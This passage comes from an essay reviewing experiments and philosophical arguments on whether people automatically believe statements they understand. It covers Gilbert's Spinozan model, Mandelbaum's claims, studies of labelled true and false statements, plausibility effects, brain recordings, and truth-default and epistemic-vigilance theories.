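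The unexpected result has a plausible explanation. As *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* points out, a Hopi sentence is useful only if it is true. Learning that a monishna is not a star tells you nothing about what a monishna is, whereas learning that Sydney is not the capital of Australia may be worth remembering. Participants may therefore have concentrated on the "true" labels, so distraction disrupted their memory for those labels more. If so, people store whichever labels seem useful, and the strict Cartesian model, in which they always mark both, is wrong too.

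*The effect of value on context and target recollection in memory* offers some support for this. When the experimenters gave priority to true sentences, the estimated probability of recollecting a sentence's context was .75 for true sentences and .51 for false ones. When they gave priority to false sentences, it was .59 for false and .50 for true. The second difference is small and the margins of error overlap, so priority seems to affect recollection, but perhaps more for true sentences than for false ones.

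*Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* reports the most rigorous of these tests, because the researchers registered their hypotheses and choice of model before collecting data. They asked 208 people to imagine that a consumer-protection institute had checked claims about fictitious brands, such as the claim that a jam was made without additives. Each person studied 60 claims. A green thumbs-up marked a claim as true, a red thumbs-down marked it as false, and 12 claims had no badge because the institute had not checked them. One group saw 36 green badges and 12 red ones, and the other saw 12 green and 36 red.

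| Estimated probability | Most claims true | Most claims false |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering a "true" badge | .62 | .61 |
| Remembering a "false" badge | .66 | .57 |
| Remembering that there was no badge | .26 | .36 |
| Guessing "true" rather than "false" for a recognised claim | .66 | .26 |

Within each group, memory for the "true" and "false" labels did not differ significantly, but guessing almost exactly followed the mix of claims people had seen. Those who had seen mostly true claims tended to guess "true", and those who had seen mostly false claims tended to guess "false". The raw percentage of correct answers was also higher for whichever label was more common, so a researcher who looked only at those percentages might have concluded that the first group had trouble remembering falsehoods and the second had trouble remembering truths.

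The strict Spinozan model cannot explain the guesses in the second group. If an unmarked claim already counts as true, people who had forgotten a badge should have answered "true" even after seeing mostly false claims. The result is compatible with a default that people can change, and with the informed Cartesian account. Undecided people may also base their guesses on the statement itself. In *The Role of Plausibility in Acceptance of Novel Propositions*, Vorms, Harris and Hahn (2019) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements about the real world. People mistook falsehoods for truths more often than truths for falsehoods when the statements were plausible, but the pattern reversed when they were implausible.

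The advertising experiment had no distraction task, and the researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of .15 between the two kinds of memory, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. A Spinozan could also object that the instructions told people to memorise the badges. Someone might remember a green thumbs-up as a picture without needing it to believe the claim. *Spinoza's error* partly answers this objection, because everyone in that study saw the same sources, and knowing which of them could be trusted helped. But the objection applies to any experiment that treats memory for a label as evidence of belief, including Gilbert's.

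### Falsehoods that influence people anyway

In experiments by Pantazi and colleagues, false statements swayed people's judgements of criminals whether or not those people were distracted, which guessing cannot easily explain. Their second experiment is the closest to a direct replication of Gilbert's sentencing study. It differed mainly in the language, the colours (green for true and red for false) and the details of the digit search.

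False statements moved the judgements of distracted readers by 1.35 standard deviations and those of undistracted readers by 1.00. Gilbert would expect a difference in this direction, but it was not significant. The experiment had only 23 distracted and 20 undistracted readers, so it could hardly have ruled out a modest effect of distraction. The distracted readers also responded correctly to only about 18% of the digit displays, so some may have largely ignored the search. As a group, though, they remembered the colours less well than the undistracted readers did. The large effect on undistracted readers is much better established than the absence of an extra effect from distraction.

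Participants' memories were similarly biased. In the audio version of the experiment, they misremembered false statements as true more often than the reverse, whether or not they were distracted. Pantazi and her co-authors did not use a multinomial model, so these errors could include guesses. Because the reports contained more true statements than false ones, participants may have learned to guess "true". The third experiment addressed this by using equal numbers of each. Its 43 undistracted participants still misremembered more false statements as true than the reverse, and judged the criminal more harshly when the false statements made his crime look worse.

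In the fourth experiment, participants read a short summary of each crime and then a list of separate statements, each with "true" or "false" printed underneath. Overall, they were no more likely to mistake false statements for true ones than the reverse. A smaller bias remained for some statements, but the list format removed most of the bias. The lists may have helped people store each statement together with its label, or the continuous story may have made the falsehoods seem to fit. Participants understood the statements in both formats, so understanding alone cannot explain why the bias was so much stronger with the story.

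Pantazi and her co-authors conclude that their results undermine Gilbert's model, even though they found a stronger truth bias than he did. They think the bias probably arises after comprehension, when people remember a statement but forget that it was false. In all three experiments with continuous reports, participants who misremembered more false statements as true were also more influenced by the false statements in their judgements (the correlations ranged from .30 to .42). They attribute the judgements to "metacognitive myopia", Fiedler's term for a tendency to rely on information while neglecting evidence about whether it is valid. They acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism directly.

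Antes and colleagues also found a strong bias with continuous stories. In their second study, 248 people read a description of an everyday event in which the colour of each sentence showed whether it was true or false. Participants later labelled sentences as true, false or new, meaning absent from the description. When they mislabelled a sentence they had read, the odds of choosing the opposite label rather than "new" were 3.68 times as high for false sentences as for true ones.

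But 30 of the 40 sentences were true. Suppose people recognised both kinds of sentence equally often, remembered both labels equally well, and guessed "true" three times out of four to match what they had read. They would then mislabel false sentences three times as often as true ones and call both kinds "new" equally often, which gives an odds ratio of 3. That is within the study's margin of error (2.90 to 4.67). Guessing may not explain the whole difference, because in the first study people recognised false sentences somewhat less often than true ones, which would bring the expected ratio below 3. Antes and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not separate memory from guessing.

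Their best evidence against guessing is that people were considerably more confident when they mistook a false sentence for a true one than when they made the opposite mistake. Someone who is guessing should not feel sure. But someone who has noticed that most of the sentences are true has good reason to be more confident when guessing "true" than when guessing "false". Remembering a sentence clearly may also make people feel that they remember its label.

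The study also varied how easy the two colours were to tell apart. If rejecting a falsehood takes extra effort, similar colours should mainly have led people to mistake false sentences for true ones. Instead, people who saw similar colours more often failed to recognise both true and false sentences, and they mixed up the labels no more often than people who saw distinct colours. Antes and colleagues conclude that neither the Spinozan nor the Cartesian model fully accounts for their results.

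## How prior knowledge and plausibility limit acceptance

Gilbert's students could not check sentences containing invented words against anything they knew, but most of what people read relates to something they already know or suspect. If the strong claim is right, this prior knowledge should make no difference at first. Mandelbaum writes that belief formation is "initially insensitive to our background beliefs", and that we generally believe what people say even when we know it is false. Readers should therefore accept "Soft soap is edible" as readily as "A twyrin is a doctor".

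### Statements that people can check

Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann tested this in *You don't have to believe everything you read* by repeating the Hopi procedure with statements about the real world. Twelve students first rated the truth of 288 statements and their own certainty. The researchers picked some statements that nearly everyone judged correctly and confidently ("Perfume contains scents", "Soft soap is edible") and others that split the raters evenly ("Krypton is a noble gas", "Toothpaste contains sulfur"). Another 36 students then studied 96 labelled statements, half of them with a tone, and later answered yes-or-no questions about them under a time limit.

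The tone lowered correct answers from 55% to 45% for falsehoods on subjects students knew little about, like the one about toothpaste. For falsehoods on subjects they knew a lot about, like the one about soap, correct answers fell from 83% to 79%, which was just short of statistical significance. The tone made no difference to true statements of either kind. So Gilbert's effect returned when students knew little about the subject, and was smaller or absent when they knew a lot, though the data don't show clearly which. The overall test for an influence of knowledge was significant, but it included statements the students had never studied, so it did not directly compare the ten-point fall with the four-point one.

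Richter and colleagues added unstudied statements and varied the time limit because students could have rejected a statement such as "soft soap is edible" using what they knew when tested, regardless of what happened during study. Tighter limits hurt accuracy badly for obscure statements and for familiar ones that students had not studied. Accuracy fell less for familiar statements that they had studied. Students therefore seem to have done some useful checking when they first read a statement, with or without the tone.

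The timing of the tone is a bigger problem. Each statement stayed on the screen for 3.4 seconds on average, and a two-second blank followed before the label and the tone. The delay mattered little with twyrins, but with soap a student had more than five seconds to believe the sentence and then reject it before any interruption. The experiment shows that knowledge protects people from ending up with a false belief, but not that they never held one. Richter and colleagues write that their experiments "certainly do not falsify" Gilbert's model, and that the data provide no evidence on whether comprehension and checking happen in sequence.

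Richter and colleagues' second experiment used only familiar statements and left out the labels. They told half of the 38 students to remember whether each statement was true, and the other half just to remember the statements. Students later judged 82% of the studied statements correctly whether or not a tone had sounded. The instructions made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence because the experiment had only a 58% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Among familiar statements they had not studied, students correctly judged 82% of the true ones but only 65% of the false ones, which looks more Spinozan. Richter and colleagues suggest that the true statements were easier to understand, and readers in a pilot study did read them faster. That may fully explain the gap, but the same numbers would also fit the idea that rejecting a statement takes extra time.

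### Knowing what would be true instead

Knowledge can also help less directly, by letting readers infer what must be true if a statement is false. Richter and colleagues describe experiments from 2005 in which Hasson, Simmons and Todorov gave people true and false information about a fictitious person. When people learned that "This person walks barefoot to work" was false, a second task made them more likely to call it true later, but the task had no such effect for "This person is a liberal." In the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false?*, the memory researcher Lisa Fazio gives the usual explanation, which is that people who learn that "Amy is liberal" is false remember that Amy is conservative.

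These participants knew nothing about the person described, but they knew enough about politics to turn "not liberal" into a positive fact they could store. Likewise, someone who reads that fire trucks are green can think of a red one. But "not barefoot" suggests no particular alternative, so the reader has to remember both the original sentence and that it is false. The Hopi sentences were all of this sort, so the tone may have disrupted participants' memory that a sentence was false, rather than their ability to disbelieve it.

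As a Spinozan can argue, people may have first accepted that Amy was liberal and then replaced that belief with its opposite. But getting from "not liberal" to "conservative" takes an extra step, and the second task didn't prevent it. So rejection is harder to disrupt than Gilbert assumed, at least when the reader has something to put in place of the rejected claim.

### Errors that follow plausibility

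Many claims fall between those about soap and those about twyrins, because people have never heard them before but find them more or less likely. In the experiment by Vorms and colleagues, people's errors with such claims depended on how plausible the claims were. *Plausibility matters* (2022), the full report, presents this result as a challenge to Gilbert's account.

This challenges the Spinozan account because interruption should leave people believing too much, never too little, yet they believed too little when claims were implausible. Guessing by how likely a claim sounds would easily explain this. A Spinozan can still reply that readers accepted the implausible claim, rejected it by themselves before the label appeared, and then failed to take in the word "true". That reply has some merit because the label comes so late in this procedure. But if it is right, the tone often interrupts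 a verdict based on plausibility, and Gilbert's own results cannot show what came before that verdict.

### Catching readers in the act of checking

Asking readers whether a statement is true might prompt them to check it, so a better experiment would test them as they read, without asking about truth. Richter and colleagues adapted the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue because they cannot help reading the word. Students saw a statement one word at a time and had to say whether the last word was spelled correctly, so the statement's truth was irrelevant to the task. But if reading "Soft soap is edible" produces a silent "no", that should interfere with answering "yes" to the spelling question.

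Students took longer to answer "yes" after false statements. The researchers had checked that the words in the false statements were about as closely associated as those in the true ones, so the delay was probably not just a reaction to words that rarely occur together.

In *Can readers ignore implausibility?*, Isberner and Richter found a similar delay with everyday events. Their readers saw "He calls the plumber" after learning that Frank had either a broken pipe or a broken leg. In one experiment they judged whether the last word was spelled correctly, and in another they judged whether it had changed colour, a task unrelated to language. The table gives the average extra time, in milliseconds, that people needed after false or implausible statements.

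| Experiment | Judgement | Extra time to answer "yes" | Extra time to answer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richter and colleagues, third experiment | Spelling | 149 | 46 |
| Richter and colleagues, fourth experiment | Spelling | 215 | 32 |
| Isberner and Richter, first experiment | Spelling | 113 | 34 |
| Isberner and Richter, second experiment | Colour change | 31 | 3 |

The colour task gives the clearest pattern but the smallest effect. Implausible sentences slowed the "yes" answers but neither slowed nor sped up the "no" answers. Isberner and Richter suggest that readers may have been less ready to accept these sentences, rather than rejecting them outright, since Frank could have had some reason to call a plumber about his leg.

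Wiswede, Koranyi and colleagues (2013), in *Validating the truth of propositions*, doubted that this checking is automatic. They noted that having to answer "correct" or "wrong", even about spelling, may lead people to evaluate everything. They also noted that Richter's statements contained no negations, so the false ones were always those whose words fitted together badly. ("A robin is not a truck" is true despite the poor fit between its words.) In their experiment, people read true and false sentences, half of them negated, and then responded to the word "true" or "false". People responded faster when the word matched the sentence's truth or falsity, but only if they also had to make true-or-false decisions on other trials. Those who compared sentences on the other trials showed no sign of having checked whether sentences were true.

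That result is evidence against routine checking, but it doesn't support Spinoza's view. If true and false sentences have the same effect on an unsuspicious reader, the reader may have accepted both or been undecided about both.

In a follow-up, *Does Validation During Language Comprehension Depend on an Evaluative Mindset?*, Isberner and Richter (2014) found that readers checked statements even when the task didn't encourage it, as long as the task made them process the meaning. *An inkblot for beliefs*, which introduces an indirect measure of what people believe, reports signs of truth evaluation without any instruction to evaluate, but these were substantially larger when some trials asked for it. Readers therefore probably do some checking unprompted and much more when they have a reason to.

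People may check claims partly against their opinions. In *More than true or false*, Abendroth and Richter (2026) measured participants' opinions on disputed subjects such as biofuels and vegan diets for children, then used the colour task with claims about those subjects. Participants were slower to answer "yes" for false claims than for true ones when the claims went against their opinions, but there was no significant difference when the claims suited their opinions. This pattern appeared in groups of 84 and 226 people, although the key statistical test was only modestly significant both times (p = .044 and .034). In the larger group, people who were asked outright judged 47% of the false claims that suited their opinions to be true, against 31% of those that didn't. They had, on average, correctly answered 30 of 40 questions about the relevant facts.

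So knowledge helps readers reject a false claim only if it comes to mind while they read, and an opinion may come to mind first. Abendroth and Richter also describe a study by Fazio and colleagues in which people read stories containing errors about simple facts. Afterwards, the readers accepted some of the errors as true, even on questions they had answered correctly two weeks earlier.

### Could the acceptance be too brief to detect?

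A defender of the strong claim can accept nearly all of this. People may believe that soft soap is edible, but too briefly for these experiments to detect. The students in the spelling task took most of a second to respond, which leaves time for a belief to form and disappear.

Recordings of brain activity give more precise timing. In a study described in *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge*, Hagoort and colleagues had people read that Dutch trains are yellow (true), white (false) or sour (nonsense). Both "white" and "sour" increased the N400, a response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word that fits badly, and people detected the falsehood as quickly as the nonsense. Richter and Rapp take this to suggest that some checking begins as soon as readers assign meanings to words. If it does, there may be no time between understanding a claim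 and checking it when readers could hold an unchecked belief.

The N400 can reflect how poorly words fit together rather than whether a sentence is false. In older work that Wiswede and colleagues cite, it was as large for "A robin is not a truck" as for "A robin is a truck". In their own data, the signal that tracked truth came later, between 500 and 1,000 milliseconds after the last word, and only in people with an evaluative mindset. Farshchi (2026), in *The N400 is not blind to truth-value violations in predictable negated contexts*, argues that the N400 does respond to falsehood when the context makes a negated sentence predictable. For less predictable sentences, a Spinozan could still argue that people believe a sentence for perhaps half a second before they evaluate it.

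Another reply is that knowledge doesn't prevent acceptance and only speeds up rejection. This fits the soap results well, but interrupting people can reveal initial acceptance only if rejection is slow and effortful. If rejection is quick and nearly effortless whenever people know something about the topic, then the evidence for initial acceptance comes entirely from topics they know nothing about, where guessing and the difficulty of remembering negations also affect the results.

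The two possibilities do make different predictions about timing. If knowledge speeds up rejection, readers should accept more, even obvious falsehoods, the earlier they are interrupted. If knowledge prevents acceptance, they should not accept obvious falsehoods however early the interruption comes. To test this, the distraction would have to begin before the sentence does, instead of several seconds after it. The spelling and colour tasks could also be adapted by varying the delay between the last word and the prompt. Just after "Soft soap is edible", a Spinozan reader should briefly be quicker to say "yes" than after a neutral string of words, and then become slower. The existing experiments varied how fast the words appeared, but not this delay, and they lacked the neutral comparison, which Isberner and Richter recommend adding.

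Distrust could limit acceptance even when people lack relevant knowledge. Richter and colleagues cite work by Schul, Mayo and Burnstein in which people saw a face they had learned to associate with false messages, followed by two words. A first word with the opposite meaning, such as "hollow" before "full", helped people respond to the second word more than a congruent word did, even though the two words were only 100 milliseconds apart. The study used single words, and thinking of an opposite is not the same as disbelieving. But the result suggests that suspicion can affect what comes to mind almost from the start. A version with whole statements would test the default claim directly.

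The strong claim is testable if its defenders say roughly how long the initial acceptance lasts or what it does. If they allow it to be arbitrarily brief and to have no effect on memory, inference or action, no experiment could count against the claim, but the initial state would no longer be acceptance in any sense that matters. Some Spinozans put the view more cautiously. According to *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, people "will often believe propositions without scrutinizing their prior plausibility". This is hard to distinguish from the default claim because it says "often" rather than "always".

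## Whether the accepted state is belief

Mandelbaum makes the bolder claim that the state produced by comprehension meets every requirement for belief. If he is right, a reader who understands a false sentence comes to believe it, however weakly, and doesn't just remember it or form a habit of answering "true".

### From thinking to believing

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If people could understand a statement without believing it, distraction would hamper belief and disbelief equally, and a warning would let people withhold belief.
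2. Distraction hampers only disbelief, and warnings do not help.
3. No rule of thumb or quirk of memory explains these results.
4. So people automatically form a mental state that treats whatever they think of as true.
5. A state is a belief if perception can cause it, if it combines with desires to produce behaviour, and if it serves as a premise in inference.
6. The automatic state does all of this.

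He concludes that thinking something means believing it, even when nobody has asserted it and it has just popped into someone's head. He offers this as a hypothesis worth taking seriously, not an established fact.

Mandelbaum bases the claim about warnings on a 1985 experiment by Wegner and two colleagues. In an earlier version, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and an experimenter told them after each pair whether they had chosen correctly. The experimenter later admitted that the feedback had been fixed in advance, but people who had heard that they were right 24 times out of 25 still thought they were better than average at the task. Wegner and his colleagues instead warned people before the task that the feedback was fixed, and people's estimates of their own ability still followed it.

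Mandelbaum relies on this result to argue against the default claim. He argues that the participants weren't merely following a rule of thumb, such as "accept what you perceive", because people can usually switch off a rule of thumb when told it doesn't apply, and the warned participants apparently couldn't. Peters suggests that they may not have thought of the warning when they estimated their scores. They may also have thought up reasons for their apparent success during the task, and kept those reasons after discounting the feedback.

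Mandelbaum writes in one place that the fast pace left the warned participants too little mental energy to reject the feedback, but in another that people in these studies had all the time they wanted to think about their abilities. If the pace was the reason, the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a warning when they aren't rushed.

The claim about memory is also shaky. In the experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, distraction did not stop people from remembering that a statement was false when its falsity was informative. Mandelbaum suggests that people remember a striking fact, such as that someone does *not* own a television, because they dwell on it. That is plausible, but if dwelling on a falsehood determines whether people remember that it is false, the same could be true of Gilbert's statements about twyrins, and the tone that distracted his subjects may simply have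 stopped them from dwelling on those statements.

### Dogs made of paper

On this view, anyone who reads "dogs are made out of paper" has come to believe it. Most readers will be sure they haven't. Mandelbaum replies that introspection gives people access to their judgements but not to their beliefs, which they often have to infer from their behaviour. Someone who wonders whether they like pinto beans, for example, may infer that they do from having ordered some last week. He also cites an experiment in which people formed beliefs about misleading pictures, such as a partly hidden snake that looked like a fish. Fifty minutes later, they were worse at remembering whether their own beliefs had been right than whether other people's had been. This shows that people have poor memories for what they used to believe, but it is weaker evidence that they are wrong about what they believe now.

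Mandelbaum's most persuasive example is an imaginary man called Fred, who is thin but worries that he has a beer gut. His friends assure him that he doesn't, and he sincerely agrees. He still turns sideways at mirrors, hesitates over fried chicken and buys baggy shirts. Mandelbaum says that Fred believes both that he has a beer gut and that he doesn't, and that the first belief is stronger because he sees his stomach every day.

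Fred's behaviour gives us a reason to credit him with a belief he denies, but we have no such reason to think that people who read that dogs are made of paper believe it. Mandelbaum accepts that this belief has almost no chance of affecting what a reader does, because the reader rejects it at once and holds a much stronger belief to the contrary. He expects a less ridiculous claim, such as that all dogs carry deadly viruses, to make readers sweat slightly when they next meet a dog. He reports no experiment on this, and imagining a diseased dog might make people sweat even if they don't believe the claim.

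Sullivan‐Bissett (2018), in *Biased by our imaginings*, mentions the paper dogs to show how far Mandelbaum departs from the ordinary notion of belief. She argues that we call a state a belief partly to explain why it behaves as it does, and that stretching the word loses this benefit. Her own subject is implicit bias, which she attributes to unconscious imagining. Imagining something means representing it without any commitment to its truth, and it can be involuntary. This account would also fit the paper dogs, since a reader may be unable to avoid imagining one and still not believe it exists.

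### A test for belief, and some hard cases

People reason from things they merely imagine as well as from things they believe, so inference alone can't distinguish the two. A mathematician can prove that there is no largest prime number by supposing that there is one and drawing conclusions until she reaches a contradiction. She uses the supposition as a premise only within the proof. A better test of belief is whether people use a statement to reach conclusions that they then hold to be true, when nobody has asked them to suppose anything.

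Suppositions usually fail this test. Mandelbaum's best evidence that they sometimes pass is how questions affect people's answers. People tend to say yes when asked whether they are happy with their social lives, and also when asked whether they are unhappy. People asked whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9 then guess that he died at 50, while those asked about 140 guess 67 (he was 78). Mandelbaum thinks people briefly believe the possibility a question raises and then look for support for it. But a question about happiness could also bring happy evenings to mind without producing any belief. And it is hard to see how someone who knows that nobody lives to 140 could believe, even weakly, that Gandhi did.

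The evidence from fiction is more mixed. Bongiorno cites several studies in which stories changed readers' beliefs about the real world, and Mandelbaum thinks his view could help explain why people fear things they know to be fictional. Yet people who read about a murder in a novel don't call the police. On the Spinozan model, absorbed readers should be especially credulous, because they have little attention to spare for rejecting each sentence. Instead, they seem to keep most of a story separate from their beliefs about the real world. What they do carry over may be background facts that they expect a novelist to get right, in which case they are trusting the author.

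Mandelbaum holds that to negate a thought is partly to reject it, so people should have to understand, and therefore believe, "surgeons are butchers" before they can understand "surgeons aren't butchers". In an experiment by Hasson and Glucksberg, people read one of these sentences and then decided whether a string of letters was a word. The negated sentence at first made them quicker to recognise "clumsy", and the negation took between half a second and a second to have an effect. This suggests that readers think of clumsy surgeons before they fully understand the sentence. But a word can come to mind more easily without anyone concluding that surgeons are clumsy, so the result doesn't show that readers believed it.

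In another experiment, Rozin and colleagues did find an effect on behaviour. People were reluctant to take sugar from a jar labelled "not poison", even though they had attached the label themselves. One could say they believed the sugar was poison because they processed that thought before the "not". Sullivan‐Bissett reports that the philosopher Neil Levy draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks a state that is unaffected by the word "not" plays a part in too few ordinary inferences to be a belief.

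Mandelbaum's rule also has odd results for longer sentences. He says that a reader of "John believes that Jesse is not a communist" first processes "Jesse is a communist" and then adds the negation. He also says that people believe every complete proposition they process, so the reader must briefly believe that Jesse is a communist, even though the sentence is only about John's opinion.

Another difficulty is that, if people believe whatever they understand, someone who reads that a meeting is on Monday, and then that it isn't, should end up believing both. Mandelbaum accepts this because he thinks psychologists find contradictory beliefs everywhere. Bongiorno suggests that people may store beliefs in separate fragments, each roughly consistent, and use different fragments in different situations. They would then need to resolve a conflict only when both beliefs are in the same fragment or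 come to mind together.

There is good reason to think people's beliefs are somewhat fragmented. But an isolated belief doesn't combine with a person's other beliefs to yield conclusions, and Mandelbaum thinks a state must be able to do this to count as a belief. The more he relies on isolation to explain why contradictions do no harm, the harder it becomes to show that the isolated states are beliefs.

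### Exposure that changes other beliefs

Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, applied a test of this kind in three preregistered experiments. They wrote 24 false statements about history and paired each with a second statement that would have to be true, or would have to be false, if the first were true. "The Tour de France has been held every year since its inception in 1903" implies that the race went ahead during the world wars, which it did not. "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986" implies that the space shuttle Columbia did not disintegrate over Texas in 2003, but it did.

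To connect the Challenger statement to the Columbia one, readers need to know that Columbia was carrying astronauts and that its disintegration would have killed them. The two statements share few words, so recognising a phrase wouldn't be enough.

People read some of the 24 premises mixed in with other statements, after a warning that some statements would be true and some false. Following a distracting task or filler questions, they rated the truth of the implied statements on a six-point scale, including those whose premises they had not seen. Reading a premise made people rate the statements it supported as truer and those it contradicted as less true.

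The effects were small. The table shows how they would change the percentage of readers who call a statement true if half would otherwise do so, leaving aside any general effect of familiarity. The percentages are converted from a simplified analysis that sorted answers into "true" and "false". Brackets show 95% credible intervals.

| Experiment | Task when first reading the premises | Answering "true" after a supporting premise | Answering "true" after a contradicting premise |
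|---|---|---|---|
| First | Judge each statement true or false | 57% (52–62) | 43% (38–48) |
| Second | Rate how interesting each statement is | 57% (52–63) | 43% (37–48) |
| Third | Pick the statement that most people would find more believable | 53% (49–57) | 47% (43–51) |

In the third experiment, the interval includes 50%, which would mean no effect. The main analysis, which used the full six-point scale, showed an effect in all three experiments, though barely in the first and third.

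People who had called a premise true in the first experiment might have felt obliged to answer consistently later, so Mikell and Powell changed the reading task. The second and third experiments didn't ask participants to commit themselves, and the third also reminded them repeatedly that statements could be false and checked that they had understood this. The main result of the third experiment held when Mikell and Powell excluded participants who had been suspicious or had guessed what the study was about.

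Fluency can't easily explain these results. Reading about Challenger might make a statement about Columbia easier to process, and because people tend to take ease as a sign of truth, the statement should then seem truer. Instead, people rated it as less true. The contradicted statements weren't less familiar in wording either, since both kinds shared about a fifth of their words with their premises. Mikell and Powell also cite an earlier experiment by Unkelbach and Rom in which people responded faster to contradictions of what they had read than to new statements, yet rated the contradictions as less true.

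So people seem to have used the premises to reach conclusions about the world, as one would expect if they believed them to some degree. This is better evidence of belief than a memory test, but it supports the default claim more than the strong claim. Mikell and Powell warned people that statements might be false, but never told them that any particular premise was false. Someone told only that a statement might be false can sensibly give it some credence if it is plausible.

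The experiments also don't show that belief came before assessment. The premises sounded reasonable, and in the first experiment people called 72% of what they initially read true, although only half of it was. They may have considered the claim about astronauts, found it likely and so believed it, as a Cartesian would expect. Or they may have stayed undecided at first, and minutes later remembered the claim but not the warning. It is also puzzling that, in the first experiment's main comparison, people didn't rate the premises as any truer for having seen them before, even though belief in the premises is supposed to have changed the other ratings. A secondary comparison, between people's first and later ratings of the same premises, did find an increase.

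Peters describes an experiment by Hasson and colleagues that tested inferences straight after reading. People saw a face with a statement such as "This person thinks that things turn out for the best", marked as true, marked as false or left unmarked. They then had to decide quickly whether "optimist" was an English word. If people take every unmarked statement to be true, they should have responded as quickly after those as after statements marked true. They were slower, and Peters concludes that they could remain neutral. The "true" label may instead have strengthened a belief they already held, since beliefs come in degrees. But that would still conflict with Gilbert's library, where an unmarked statement is equivalent to a true one.

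Whether exposure produces belief also matters for how people choose what to read. In a 2014 essay, Levy and Mandelbaum argued that people who know they believe whatever they think about have a duty to consider this when they choose, say, a television channel. They compare it to the duty to consider risks before acting. Peters objects that knowing about the tendency might weaken it, and that nobody has tested this. He points to a study by Moskowitz and Li in which people who first wrote about a time they had failed to treat Black men as equals then showed less automatic stereotyping, without consciously trying to. The study shows that some automatic responses can change in this way, but stereotyping isn't the same as believing a sentence. Levy and Mandelbaum's advice doesn't depend on people believing everything they think about, since even a modest tendency to absorb what they read would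 be reason enough to choose sources carefully.

### Brain activity during a shell game

If people have to undo a belief in order to merely think about something, the extra work might show up in their brain activity. Bernhard, Frankland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evidence for Spinozan "Unbelieving" in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex*. They scanned 70 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The participants played a version of the shell game, in which an object is hidden in one of several places. The researchers led them to believe that, for example, a dog was in the upper right corner, to want it to be there, or just to think about it being there.

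The right inferior frontal gyrus, part of the prefrontal cortex, was more active when people thought about a location without believing that the dog was there. This was true whether or not they would get a reward if it was there. Bernhard and colleagues interpret this activity as the brain inhibiting a belief that would otherwise form.

The experiment improves on studies of true and false labels because it compares different attitudes to the same kind of simple proposition. It counts against any account on which entertaining a thought takes no more work than believing it, but it doesn't show what the extra work is for. The same region is active when people stop a movement they were about to make, which fits the idea that the extra work is inhibition, but similar areas also respond when people deal with conflicting information. Even if the mind is Cartesian, a player who thinks about the dog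 in one corner without believing it is there may have to keep that thought separate from what they know about the game.

fMRI also measures a blood response that unfolds over several seconds, so an average difference in activity can't show whether a belief formed and then disappeared or never formed. Even if Bernhard and colleagues' interpretation is right, inhibition might stop a belief from forming, which would contradict the strong claim.

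Unlike scans, studies of brain damage can show whether a region is needed for disbelief. *A Neuropsychological Test of Belief and Doubt* (2012) reports that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain near the midline, were more credulous about misleading advertisements. Mandelbaum cites this line of work as evidence that people can lose the ability to reject statements while keeping the ability to believe them. This suggests that disbelief needs something that belief doesn't, although under either model, damage that makes people worse at checking claims could also make them more credulous.

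The studies also don't point to a single place in the brain. *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief* describes a scanning study in which belief and disbelief differed in the ventromedial area, mainly because activity there dropped further when people disbelieved a statement. That study compared belief with disbelief, whereas Bernhard and colleagues compared belief with mere thought, so the two results neither conflict with nor confirm each other.

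### Trust by default and vigilance

Some theorists agree that people are trusting, but not that they believe whatever they understand. Timothy Levine, who studies deception, argues in his truth-default theory that people presume others are being honest, usually without considering the alternative, until something makes them suspicious. The trigger may be an obvious motive to lie, a story that doesn't make sense or a warning from someone else. The presumption makes people poor at spotting lies, but it serves them well because most speakers are honest most of the time.

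Levine's theory is about trust in speakers, so it makes no prediction about a thought that pops into someone's head. It also allows that a person who already distrusts a salesman can doubt his next sentence without first believing it. The theory would therefore explain much of the truth bias in everyday conversation even if Mandelbaum were wrong that people automatically believe what they understand.

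Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and their colleagues put more emphasis on people's defences, which they named epistemic vigilance in 2010. They argue on evolutionary grounds that if listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them, and listening would stop being worthwhile. Since people still listen to one another, they must have ways of checking whether a speaker is competent and honest, and whether a message fits what they already know. Vigilance differs from constant suspicion because, as Mercier stresses, the same mechanisms also make people open to useful information. He also stresses that propaganda and advertising persuade far fewer people than is commonly thought.

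Mercier expects people to lean towards rejecting messages that clash with what they know or come from untrustworthy sources, even when they think quickly and without reflection. Peters supports this view with the spelling experiments by Richter and colleagues. Participants had no reason to check whether the sentence "soft soap is edible" was true, and people seldom make a mental effort without a reason. Yet the sentence's falsehood still slowed them down, so they probably rejected it automatically. Even if they only hesitated, some checking seems to take little effort.

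In *Belief*, Nicolas Porot and Mandelbaum reply to the vigilance theorists. They argue that the two views are compatible, because vigilance describes the Spinozan model's existing rejection system, which people use mostly when they expect something false. They also object to explaining belief by its role in communication. Many animals have beliefs about food, rivals and places without anything like human conversation, so belief must be older than the need to guard against liars.

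The point about animals is a good argument against the view that belief evolved for communication. It has less bearing on what happens when an adult reads a sentence, because evolution could have added a check before acceptance as easily as one after it.

Porot and Mandelbaum also argue that constant vigilance can't explain the experimental evidence. If people were always on guard, the timing of a fact-check shouldn't matter, but Brashier and colleagues found that "true" and "false" labels worked better after a headline than alongside it. On the Spinozan account, a startling headline takes up attention, so people may fail to apply a label they see at the same time. That is possible, but a later label may also work better because it is easier to remember, whatever people believed in the meantime.

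They dismiss the guessing explanation of Gilbert's results mainly because, they say, the studies behind it usually left out the second task. But Street and Kingstone's experiment with the "unsure" button and Nadarevic and Erdfelder's 2019 study both kept it. They also argue, more convincingly, that a habit of guessing "true" would be poor evidence of vigilance.

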